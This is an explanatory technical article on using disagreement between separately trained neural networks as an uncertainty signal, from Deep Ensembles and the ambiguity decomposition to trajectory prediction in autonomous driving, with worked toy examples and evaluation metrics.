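# Ensemble disagreement as an uncertainty signal without labels, from Deep Ensembles to trajectory prediction

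## What disagreement between models is used for, and how it is tested

Ensemble disagreement is the amount by which several models, trained separately for the same task, differ in their predictions for one input. Suppose five neural networks have learned from traffic recordings to predict where a car will be in three seconds. On a straight, empty road, their predictions lie within half a metre of one another. Near a junction half covered in snow, they lie up to twelve metres apart. Anyone can measure these distances without knowing where either car will go. It is natural to trust the widely spread predictions less, but experiments are needed to show whether that is justified and for which kinds of error.

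An ensemble here is a set of separately trained models, called members. Their training must differ in some way, since identical training would produce identical networks. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains five members from different random starting weights, each with the training data in a different order. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) also gives each member its own random sample of the training set, in which some recordings appear twice and others not at all. Both are forms of Deep Ensembles, a method from 2017. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) also uses "ensemble" for one network run several times with random parts switched off (dropout). These copies share a single training run, so they are not members in the sense used here.

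A prediction can be uncertain because the same situation can develop in more than one way. If a car waits at a T-junction without indicating, no amount of training data would settle whether it will turn left or right. This is ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty. A prediction can also be uncertain because the model hasn't learned enough, which is called model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. A network trained only on dry streets in Moscow may predict poorly on a snowy street in Ann Arbor, and more or better recordings would help. The change from Moscow to Ann Arbor is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it now receives. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for such shifts, with 600,000 scenes that Yandex's self-driving cars recorded in six places.

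Disagreement is meant to measure ignorance separately from ambiguity. If all five members of an ensemble give left and right a probability of one half each, they don't disagree, though their combined prediction is as uncertain as it can be. If three members are certain of left and two are certain of right, the combined prediction is similar (60 to 40), but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. For predicted positions, *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) writes this as a sum. The variance of the combined prediction equals the average of the members' variances, which represents ambiguity, plus the variance of their mean predictions, which represents ignorance. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses the same sum for covariance matrices. The sum is exact, but treating its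 terms as ambiguity and ignorance is an interpretation, since five members that have all missed the same thing show no variance between their means despite their ignorance.

Most proposed uses of disagreement involve deciding when to stop relying on a model. Malinin and colleagues suggest that a car could drive more cautiously or ask a remote operator for help. It could also hand control to the person at the wheel. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) proposes using disagreement to find situations for the next round of training. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a driving agent's epistemic uncertainty by the average distance between the outputs of several network heads. These heads share one encoder, so they are less independent than fully separate networks.

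### What "without labels" covers

A label is the right answer for an input. For a predicted path, it is the path the car then took. Disagreement can be computed without labels because it compares the ensemble members' predictions only with one another. Labels are still needed to train the members and to measure their errors when testing whether large disagreement goes with large error.

The same holds for most alarms. An engineer can flag the 5% of scenes with the largest disagreement using only the scores, but she needs scenes with known outcomes to learn how many bad predictions this catches, or to choose a threshold that catches 90% of them. Malinin and colleagues test this by sorting recorded predictions twice, once into acceptable and unacceptable using an error threshold, and once by score using an uncertainty threshold. They then measure how well the two sortings match.

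In trajectory prediction, most labels can be obtained by waiting to see what happens. Each scene in *Shifts* lasts ten seconds, with positions given five times a second. The model receives the first five seconds, and the last five serve as the ground truth. A label-free score is therefore useful largely because it is available when the car has to decide whether to brake, before the true future positions are known.

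The other case is missing tracks, since some vehicles in *Shifts* lack part of their 25 future positions because something hid them or the perception system failed to follow them. Trackers also make mistakes, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists swapping the identities of two road users among those that degrade prediction. Checking such tracks by hand takes a lot of work, and disagreement could help to choose which ones to check. But Malinin and colleagues evaluate only vehicles with a complete future track. A good result on those vehicles is weak evidence about the incomplete ones, where a substitute for labels would be most useful.

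### Predicted paths and their errors

A trajectory prediction model takes in a road user's recent track, often with speed and heading, and the tracks of others nearby. Many models also use a detailed map of lanes, crosswalks and signs, and some work directly from camera, radar or laser data (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, survey, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*). The output may be a single path, but a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left can do either, so many models return several paths, each with a probability. Each distinct possible future, such as the left turn, is called a mode.

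The usual errors are distances in metres. Let p₁, …, p_T be the predicted positions at T moments and y₁, …, y_T the true ones. The average displacement error is the mean distance between them, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last moment:

ADE = (1/T) · (‖p₁ − y₁‖ + … + ‖p_T − y_T‖)

FDE = ‖p_T − y_T‖

For a model that returns k paths, minADE is the ADE of the path closest to the truth. This sensibly avoids penalising a model for including a left turn that the driver could have made but did not. It is also lenient, because it ignores the errors of the other paths. Five paths with ADEs of 0.5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 metres have a minADE of 0.5 metres, which is better than the minADE of five paths that are all one metre off.

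Malinin and colleagues saw the effect of this leniency when they compared two five-member ensembles on their full evaluation set. One was made of simple behavioural-cloning networks, which learn to copy recorded driving, and the other of networks called Deep Imitative Models. The Deep Imitative Models had the lower minADE, 0.77 metres against 0.82. But when every path counted in proportion to its stated probability, the behavioural-cloning networks had the lower error, 1.08 metres against 1.49. The researchers think this is probably because the Deep Imitative Models spread their paths more widely, so that one of them more often came close to the true path.

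At a T-junction where half the cars turn left and half turn right, a model can minimise the probability-weighted error by predicting that every car drives straight ahead, where there is no road. Malinin and colleagues therefore added a likelihood-based measure (cNLL), which is lowest when the model predicts a path for each turn and gives each path the correct probability.

The choice of error metric affects any test of disagreement. Members may differ widely over paths the driver never takes while one path in the combined set is nearly right. In that case minADE is small, so the disagreement looks like a false alarm. With the weighted error, the same scene could count as a correct warning.

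### Four tests on five scenes

The following numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand. Disagreement is the typical distance between the members' predictions, although sets of several paths need more careful scores. The error is minADE, and an error above two metres counts as a failure.

| Scene | Place in training data? | Disagreement (m) | Error (m) | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
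| A: car alone on a straight road | yes | 0.2 | 0.4 | no |
| B: car in slow traffic | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| C: parked car pulls out | yes | 0.6 | 2.4 | yes |
| D: car at a wide junction | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | no |
| E: car on a snowy road | no | 1.8 | 3.6 | yes |

In Scene C, all five members predicted that the parked car would stay where it was, so their disagreement was fairly low even though they were all wrong.

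The Pearson correlation measures how close the points for disagreement and error are to a rising straight line, with 1 for a perfect line and 0 for no linear relation. It is sensitive to extreme cases. For the table it is 0.82, but without scene E it drops to 0.37. Distelzweig and colleagues use this test, with minADE over five paths as the error.

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each number with its rank and then applies the same calculation. Only C and D are out of order, so the result is 0.90, and without scene E it is still 0.80. When a few scenes have very large errors, as is common on the road, the two coefficients can differ considerably for the same score.

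AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when each case is either a failure or not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has two failures and three non-failures, which make six pairs. Disagreement is higher for the failure in five of them, and the exception is failure C, which scores below non-failure D. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Shao and colleagues use AUROC where their model has to classify a manoeuvre as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopping, since such an answer is either right or wrong. They call it unsuitable for path errors. A path error is a distance, so the AUROC depends on how large an error must be to count as a failure. With a limit of 0.8 metres, scene D would also be a failure, and the AUROC would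 be 1.

A retention curve avoids the limit. One starts with the average error over all scenes, removes the model's prediction for the scene with the highest disagreement, recomputes the average, and repeats this for the scene with the next-highest disagreement. Malinin and colleagues replace each removed prediction with the true answer, as if the car had consulted a person who is always right, so the error for that scene becomes zero and the average still covers all scenes. Shao and colleagues drop the scene and average over the remaining ones.

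| Predictions kept | Replaced by truth, ordered by disagreement (m) | Replaced by truth, best possible order (m) | Dropped, ordered by disagreement (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

R-AUC is the area under this curve as the share of predictions kept runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. With replacement, it is 0.53 for disagreement, compared with 0.47 for the best possible order and an expected 0.80 for a random one. The curve for the dropped version rises slightly from four scenes to three because scene D is dropped before scene C, which has a larger error. R-AUC depends on both the size of the errors and how well disagreement orders them. Halving every error in the table would halve R-AUC without improving the ordering, so a comparison between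 two models also needs to include their average errors.

### Ranking errors, recognising the unfamiliar, and stating a size

All four tests measure how well disagreement ranks inputs by error. Researchers also claim that disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs. They usually test this with AUROC too, but for separating shifted scenes, rather than failures, from the rest, so AUROCs from two papers can measure different things. In the toy table, scenes B and E come from places outside the training data. Disagreement separates them from the other scenes with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.83 for failures.

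On real data the gap can be reversed. In the weather part of *Shifts*, Malinin and colleagues trained ten models to predict air temperature and compared several scores from the same ensemble. The variance of the members' mean predictions, which measures disagreement alone, detected data from unfamiliar climates and seasons with an AUROC of 78%, against 66% for total variance, which also includes ambiguity. Total variance was slightly better at separating acceptable predictions from unacceptable ones, scoring 52.4 against 49.8 (higher is better). Shao and colleagues report a similar result for manoeuvres, where a disagreement score reflected the novelty of new scenes but was not good enough on its own for finding misclassifications.

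Researchers disagree about what the score should do in a case like scene B, where the place is new and the prediction is good. Malinin and colleagues consider low uncertainty correct there, because a model may be robust to some shifts and the score should follow the error. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, want a warning even when uncertainty is low, since the scene is unlike anything in training. They build two separate components instead of an ensemble. One scores novelty, and the other learns from recorded errors to predict the error. If both views are reasonable, a single number cannot satisfy them in scene B.

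The third claim is that the disagreement is about as large as the error, so one metre between members means about one metre between prediction and truth. This is a claim about calibration, the match between estimated uncertainty and actual error. None of the four tests measures calibration, because multiplying every disagreement in the table by ten would leave the two correlations, the AUROC, and the R-AUC unchanged. Testing it requires grouping scenes by disagreement and comparing each group's disagreement with its measured error in metres. In the toy table, the error ranges from one to four times the disagreement, and the ratio is highest in scene C, where the members agreed on the wrong answer.

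## How Deep Ensembles obtain uncertainty from several networks

Researchers compared the answers of several models long before Deep Ensembles, to decide which examples were worth labelling or to make predictions more accurate. Deep Ensembles added a third use, estimating how uncertain a prediction is.

### Query by committee and bagging

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed using disagreement between models to choose training examples. The method suits problems where each label is expensive. An even number of models learn from the same labelled examples, and each model is picked at random from all those that fit the examples perfectly. The algorithm then finds an input that half of the models classify as positive and half as negative, obtains its label, adds it to the training set and retrains the models.

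The simplest case Seung and his co-authors studied is a guessing game. A teacher has a secret threshold between 0 and 1 and will say whether any given number lies above or below it. Suppose the answers so far place the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Each model puts its own threshold somewhere in that interval, so all of them agree, correctly, about 0.2 and 0.9. They can disagree only about numbers between 0.4 and 0.6, and only labels for those numbers provide new information. A number chosen at random misses the interval 80% of the time. One that splits a large committee evenly lies near 0.5, and its label cuts the interval roughly in half. Choosing such numbers therefore makes the error fall exponentially with the number of labels, while with random numbers it falls much more slowly, as an inverse power. The same contrast appeared for perceptrons, which are simple one-layer classifiers,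 although a committee of two did hardly better than random choice at the start.

In both toy problems, unlike in traffic, the label is a fixed function of the input and one of the candidate models is exactly right. Since the label is unambiguous, any disagreement between the models must come from ignorance about which one is right.

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) combines models to improve accuracy. Bagging draws N examples at random, with replacement, from a training set of N examples and trains a model on this sample. It repeats this many times, then averages the models' predictions if they are numbers or takes a vote if they are classes. Bagging with 50 decision trees reduced misclassification by 6% to 77%, depending on the data set. With 25 trees that predict numbers, it reduced the mean squared error by 21% to 46%.

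Bagging works only if small changes to the training set produce large changes in the model. Breiman calls such methods unstable and counts decision trees and neural networks among them. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are stable, and bagging can make a stable method slightly worse. For squared error, he proves that averaging models trained on different training sets never increases the expected error, and that it helps more when the models vary more (the next section gives the exact relation for a single input). Breiman averages this variation away and does not use it as a warning about particular inputs.

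His later random forests also randomise which features each tree may use at a branch. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) summarises his result that the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them set an upper limit on a forest's error. A good ensemble therefore needs members that are accurate on their own but make different mistakes.

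### Training the members

Lakshminarayanan and two colleagues at DeepMind applied this idea to uncertainty. Their paper first appeared in 2016, but the method is usually dated to 2017, when the paper was presented at NeurIPS. They proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights and are harder to implement and slower to train.

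An ordinary network for predicting a number returns only that number, and training minimises its squared error. Nothing in the output indicates how wrong it might be. Each network in a Deep Ensemble returns two values for an input x, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). A smooth function keeps the variance positive. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the true value y under a normal distribution with that mean and variance:

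loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

The first term penalizes large predicted variances, and the second penalizes errors more heavily when the predicted variance is small. Suppose the prediction is off by 2. Leaving out the constant, the loss is 2.00 if the predicted variance is 1, 1.19 if it is 4, and 1.51 if it is 16. The loss is lowest at 4, the square of the error. Because the error on a new input isn't known in advance, the network does best by predicting the average squared error for similar inputs. It therefore learns to express ambiguity from ordinary training data, without ambiguity labels.

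The negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. Classifiers don't need a second output because their usual cross-entropy loss is already a proper scoring rule.

Adversarial training is an optional step. For each training input, the algorithm shifts every feature by 1% of its range in the direction that would increase the loss. The network must predict the original label for the shifted input too, so its predictions change more smoothly around the training data. On handwritten digits, adversarial training improved ensembles of every size tested. On photographs of house numbers, it helped mainly when there was only one network, and on the regression benchmarks it made no significant difference.

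Every member then trains separately on the whole training set, from its own random starting weights and with the examples in its own random order. The researchers tried bagging, which trains each member on a bootstrap sample, and found that it made results worse. They point out that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, since the chance of drawing a given example at least once from a training set of N examples is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1 − 1/e as N grows. Decision trees may need this loss of data to differ from one another, but neural networks already differ because of their random starting weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* nevertheless uses bootstrap samples.

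The recommended number of members is five. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, but each trains independently, so they can train at the same time on different machines.

### Combining the means and variances

The ensemble gives all members equal weight. For classification, it averages their predicted probabilities. For regression, it averages their normal distributions, which gives a distribution that can have several peaks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues approximate this with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

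Let μ₁, …, μ_M be the members' means, σ₁², …, σ_M² their variances, and μ* the average of the means. To draw a value from the combined distribution, one picks a member at random and then draws from its normal distribution. The average square of a value drawn from member m is σ_m² + μ_m². Averaging over members and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the combined variance:

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ*²

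The terms can then be regrouped:

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + [(1/M) Σ μ_m² − μ*²]

This is the sum from the previous section, with the disagreement in the bracket.

Suppose five members predict 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 metres, each with a variance of 4. Their average is 10. Two predictions differ from it by one metre, so the variance of the means is (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. The combined variance is 4 + 0.4 = 4.4, and disagreement makes up only 9% of it. Without the disagreement term, the standard deviation would drop from 2.10 to 2.00 metres.

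For a second input, let the means be 8, 12, 10, 10 and 10, each with a variance of 1. Disagreement is 1.6, four times that of the first input, but total uncertainty is only 2.6. The first input therefore ranks as more uncertain by the total but less uncertain by disagreement. An experiment showing that the combined variance of a Deep Ensemble works well therefore doesn't establish whether disagreement alone does.

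### Tests of the variance

When the paper appeared, many engineers already trained several networks to minimise squared error and used the variance of the networks' predictions as the uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared this simpler method with their own, first on twenty noisy points from the curve y = x³ and then on standard regression data sets. The following table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data for five of these data sets, where lower is better.

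| Data set | 5 networks, variance of predictions only | 10 networks, variance of predictions only | 1 network, learned variance | 5 networks, learned variance plus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 25.73 | 2.87 | 2.83 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |

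On the first four data sets, a single network with a learned variance did far better than ten networks trained on squared error, whose only uncertainty was their disagreement. On naval propulsion, all four methods were close together. The networks trained on squared error did worse because of their uncertainty estimates, since the typical error of their predictions was equal to or lower than that of the full Deep Ensemble on all five data sets.

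A calibration test on another data set, Year Prediction MSD, showed that the variance from disagreement alone was too small. The researchers used each mean and variance to compute an interval that should contain the true value 80% of the time. When the variance came from disagreement alone, these intervals contained only 20% of the true values. With learned variances, the intervals contained close to the stated shares of true values.

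In the example with five members, suppose the true values scatter around 10 with a variance of 4. If an engineer keeps only the disagreement of 0.4, the 80% interval extends just 0.8 metres to either side and contains about 31% of the true values. The members agree fairly well on the average outcome, but their agreement doesn't indicate how far single outcomes fall from it.

These results are evidence against using disagreement to estimate the size of the error. They provide little evidence about using it to rank inputs, which the paper did not test on the regression data.

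Later descriptions of Deep Ensembles often leave out the learned variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes the method as training several networks with the same architecture from different starting weights and treating the spread of their predictions as epistemic uncertainty. It then reports a band of two standard deviations across ten networks that each return a single value, which is the simpler method from the first columns of the table. Leaving out the learned variance may matter little if a crash simulation gives nearly the same result every time, but the 2016 calibration results for learned variance don't apply to this simpler method. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also measures uncertainty by spread, using the standard deviation of the members'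 probabilities rather than the entropy or top probability of their average.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also compared their full method with two approximate Bayesian methods, one of them the single-network method Monte Carlo dropout, on ten data sets, using small networks with one hidden layer. On the Energy data, the ensemble had a better negative log-likelihood than dropout (1.38 against 1.99) but a higher typical error (2.09 against 1.66). The researchers attribute such higher errors to training on likelihood instead of squared error. On other data sets, the negative log-likelihoods were nearly equal, such as 3.06 for the ensemble and 3.04 for dropout on Concrete.

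The experiment on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, tested only the effect of adding networks. The most probable class was wrong for 22.2% of the images with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.959 to 0.809 to 0.789. Most of the gain came with the first five networks, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still gives five as a common choice, with diminishing returns beyond it.

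### Tests on unseen classes

The researchers also wanted the ensemble to be less certain about kinds of images it had not been trained on. They trained networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and then showed them NotMNIST, which contains letters in images of the same size. The networks can only choose between the ten digits, so every answer is wrong. A good model should therefore spread its probability over many digits.

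The researchers measured uncertainty as the entropy of the combined prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Entropy stayed low on digits but rose on letters as they added members. It rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which still gave highly confident predictions for some letters. They saw a similar pattern after training on house numbers and testing on photographs of objects, and after training on ImageNet's dogs and testing on its other classes. In the dog experiment, they also looked at the probability of the top class.

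A further test mixed digits and letters. The researchers measured accuracy only on images whose top class had a probability above a given threshold. At high thresholds, the ensemble was much more accurate than dropout, which still made confident mistakes.

The entropy and the top probability are both computed from the combined prediction, so they measure total uncertainty. Some of the rise in entropy must still come from disagreement. The entropy of an average equals the members' average entropy plus a disagreement term (derived in a later section), and adding more networks of the same kind should leave the average entropy roughly unchanged. But these experiments don't show how well disagreement alone would separate letters from digits, or whether it would do better or worse than total uncertainty.

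The paper does define disagreement for classifiers, in a footnote:

disagreement = Σ KL(p_m ‖ p_E)

Here p_m is the prediction of member m, p_E is the ensemble's average prediction, and the sum runs over all members. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The researchers used this quantity only to select images to show readers, and reported no detection rate or correlation. The letters with the highest disagreement looked unlike any digit. Agreement was highest for the letter I, which resembles a 1. On these images the members all make the same mistake, so the disagreement score is low and doesn't reveal the error.

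### Why different starting weights give different networks

The members of a Deep Ensemble have the same architecture and training data, but they can still differ because their training starts from different weights. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated these differences with image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles*. A network has a very large number of weights, and many combinations of them fit the training data about equally well. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, and the combination it reaches depends on the starting weights.

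"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compares networks saved at different moments of one training run with networks from separate runs. Networks saved within one run gave largely the same labels to test images. Networks from separate runs were about equally accurate but disagreed on many more images, and their weights had almost no similarity. The paper also connects two such networks by a curved path through the space of weights. Accuracy hardly changed along this path but the predictions did, which shows that equally accurate networks can compute different functions.

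Their most direct measurement used networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on images of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. Disagreement between five networks, computed with the same sum of KL divergences, was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for five versions from one run. Methods that sample new weights around a single trained network gave between 0.034 and 0.155. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, dropout samples also stayed close to the network they came from. These results support training separate members, but they do not show how well disagreement identifies unfamiliar images.

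Fort and colleagues also separated the effects of starting weights and data order. Both made the networks differ, but starting weights had the larger effect. Data order mattered more at high learning rates, where each batch of examples moves the weights further. Runs with the same starting weights and the same batches ended with exactly the same predictions on Google's TPU chips, but not on graphics processors.

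Random starting weights produce only limited variety among ensemble members. Suppose two classifiers for ten classes are each right on 90% of images. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one would be wrong on 18% of images and both would be wrong, with different answers, on another 0.9%, so they would disagree on about 19%. Fort and colleagues computed this upper limit for their own networks and found that independently trained ones stayed below it. The members' mistakes are therefore partly related, even with separate starting weights.

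### Whether one larger network would do as well

An ensemble of four networks has four times as many weights as one member, so it seems fair to compare it with a single network about as large as the whole ensemble. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison and also examines whether disagreement is what makes ensembles more uncertain on unfamiliar data.

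To answer the second question, they measured a classifier's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. With this measure, the uncertainty of the combined prediction is exactly the members' average uncertainty plus the variance between them. In the earlier example of five members choosing between left and right, if all five are undecided, the average uncertainty is 0.5 and the variance is zero. If three are certain of left and two are certain of right, the average uncertainty is zero and the variance is 0.48.

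The researchers trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members, and tested them on familiar and shifted images. The shifted images showed the same classes but came from new collections or had artificial blur, fog and similar damage. As expected, the variance was higher on shifted images. When the researchers compared only images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the difference shrank to at most a few percentage points and was often not statistically significant. The members disagreed more on the shifted sets because those sets contained more images about which each member was already unsure.

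This conflicts with the usual interpretation of the two terms, in which variance measures ignorance and the members' own uncertainty measures ambiguity. Under that interpretation, a shifted image should have more variance than a familiar image that is equally ambiguous. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in using ensembles to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

The comparison with a larger network matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider version of the same type. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, so lower is better. Both scored about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high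 as between two equally good single networks.

For the Brier score, disagreement measured as the variance between members exactly equals the amount by which the ensemble improves on its average member on an image. High variance on an image therefore suggests that a larger network would also do better there. High variance can still help identify poor predictions, but it may provide little information that a good single network could not.

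The researchers also used 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on familiar images largely determines its accuracy on shifted ones. The ensembles followed the same trend, so they were better on shifted images only to the extent that they were better in general.

Abe and colleagues call ensembles a reliable way to improve a network and note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. But they warn against assuming that disagreement reliably measures model uncertainty when the true answers are missing, which is when people most want to use it.

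It is uncertain how far this carries over to predicted paths. All their experiments were in image classification, where every network already outputs a probability for each class. A network that outputs one path without a variance gives no uncertainty estimate of its own, so disagreement may be the only score available. The weather test by Malinin and colleagues gives another reason for doubt, because disagreement alone detected unfamiliar climates and seasons better than total variance did. If disagreement had merely followed the members' own uncertainty, the two scores would probably have performed about equally.

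Researchers also disagree about how ensembles relate to Bayesian theory. Some regard the members of an ensemble as samples from the models that remain plausible after seeing the data. Abe and colleagues think their results speak against this view, because exact Bayesian inference gave more variance on unfamiliar inputs even at equal noise. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025), a position paper, argues instead that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging if the data determine the prior, the distribution over weights assumed before training. This argument may change what the method is called, but it doesn't change the measured similarity between familiar and shifted images. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still lists the work of Abe and colleagues as a caution against treating ensembles as the gold standard.

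Xia and Bouganis (2023) give more favourable evidence for ensembles in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained image classifiers of five sizes in each of two families on ImageNet, then compared enlarging a network to adding a second one of the same size. They measured how many images from classes outside ImageNet a detector wrongly accepted as familiar. Adding a second network consistently reduced this number. Enlarging the network often reduced it too, but not always. It did not help one family on pictures of plants, for example. Both these results and those of Abe and colleagues can be true, because the shifted test sets of Abe and colleagues did not include unseen classes.

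Xia and Bouganis also reduced the computation by running the second network only when the first one's uncertainty was close to the threshold for accepting or rejecting an image. At a 5% error rate among accepted images, a pair of ResNet-50 networks run this way could accept 57.0% of all images, compared with 54.2% for one network and 57.5% for the full pair. This took about 20% more computation than one network, while the full pair took 100% more.

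None of these gains required a disagreement score. Xia and Bouganis used the top probability of the combined prediction to reject likely mistakes. To detect unseen classes, they computed an uncertainty score for each network and averaged the two, so disagreement between the networks added nothing to an image's score.

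## Which errors make the models disagree and which do not

In scene C of the toy table, all five members predicted that a parked car would stay parked, but it pulled out. An equation from 1994 shows how an ensemble can be wrong without its members disagreeing. It relates the error of the ensemble's average prediction on a single input to the members' errors and their disagreement.

### The ambiguity decomposition

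The equation comes from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Let f₁, …, f_M be the members' predictions for one input, f* their average and y the true value. The error of member m has two parts, the distance from the member to the average and the distance from the average to the truth:

f_m − y = (f_m − f*) + (f* − y)

Squaring both sides gives

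(f_m − y)² = (f_m − f*)² + (f* − y)² + 2 (f_m − f*)(f* − y)

The next step is to average this over all members. In the last term, f* − y is the same for every member, and the differences f_m − f* add up to zero because f* is the average. The last term therefore disappears, and rearranging the others gives

(f* − y)² = (1/M) Σ (f_m − y)² − (1/M) Σ (f_m − f*)²

The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured here as the variance of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby called this variance the ensemble's ambiguity, so the equation is known as the "ambiguity decomposition". The term does not refer to ambiguity about what will happen next.

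In the following three cases the true value is 0.

| Predictions | Average prediction | Members' average squared error | Disagreement | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 11, 12, 13 | 12 | 144.67 | 0.67 | 144 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |

In the second case, every prediction is ten higher than in the first. Disagreement stays the same, but the ensemble's error is 36 times as large. In the third case, disagreement is four times as large, so an engineer who ranked these inputs by disagreement would check it first, even though its average is the only one that is exactly right.

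The members' average squared error must be at least as large as their disagreement, because the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that large disagreement therefore always means a large average error among the members, but that small disagreement does not mean a small one. This bound does not apply to the error of the average prediction, as the third case shows, so it is more useful for a car that follows one member than for a car that follows the average of all five.

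They used this bound to extend query by committee to numerical predictions. Five networks learned a square wave, a function that jumps between two values, from labelled examples added one at a time. Choosing the input on which the networks disagreed most, out of 800 random ones, gave a lower error than labelling inputs at random, and the results varied less between runs. As in the guessing game that Seung and colleagues studied, the labels contained no noise.

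The equation subtracts disagreement from the members' average error, so if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more has the better average prediction. This is why Krogh and Vedelsby wanted their networks to disagree. A warning signal, however, needs disagreement to be higher on the inputs where the ensemble is more wrong. That happens only if the members' average error grows more than their disagreement from one input to the next.

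*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* gives the proof for any outcome y, including a random one, and notes that the equation applies only to squared error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses the equation for yes/no forecasts and cites an extension to other losses, including the logarithmic score, that replaces the variance with other measures of disagreement. The equation holds for each coordinate of a predicted position, and therefore for the squared distance. It doesn't hold for minADE, which picks the closest of several paths instead of averaging them.

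### Shared error, individual error and chance

To see when disagreement should follow error from one input to another, it helps to separate the sources of error. For an input x, let t be the average outcome over all the times this input could occur. A simple model then describes the prediction of member m and the outcome as

f_m = t + b + d_m

y = t + e

Here b is the error shared by all members. The deviation d_m is specific to member m, has mean zero and variance v, and is independent of the other members' deviations. The last term, e, is the part of the outcome due to chance, with mean zero and variance s. b, v and s can all differ between inputs.

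The ensemble's error is f* − y = b + d* − e, where d* is the average of the M deviations. An average of M independent deviations has variance v/M. Since d* and e are independent and zero on average, the products between the terms vanish, which leaves

expected squared error of the ensemble = b² + v/M + s

Disagreement depends on f_m − f*, which equals d_m − d*. The shared error cancels, and the outcome never enters, so

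expected disagreement = (1 − 1/M) v

The invented inputs below illustrate the two formulas for an ensemble of five. The shared error is in metres, and everything else is in square metres.

| Input | b | v | s | Expected disagreement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar road | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Rare road layout | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 5.50 |
| Cyclist whose type of track has wrong labels | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 9.12 |
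| Junction where left and right are equally likely | 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.08 | 9.02 |
| Road where members err in different directions | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 4.00 | 1.10 |

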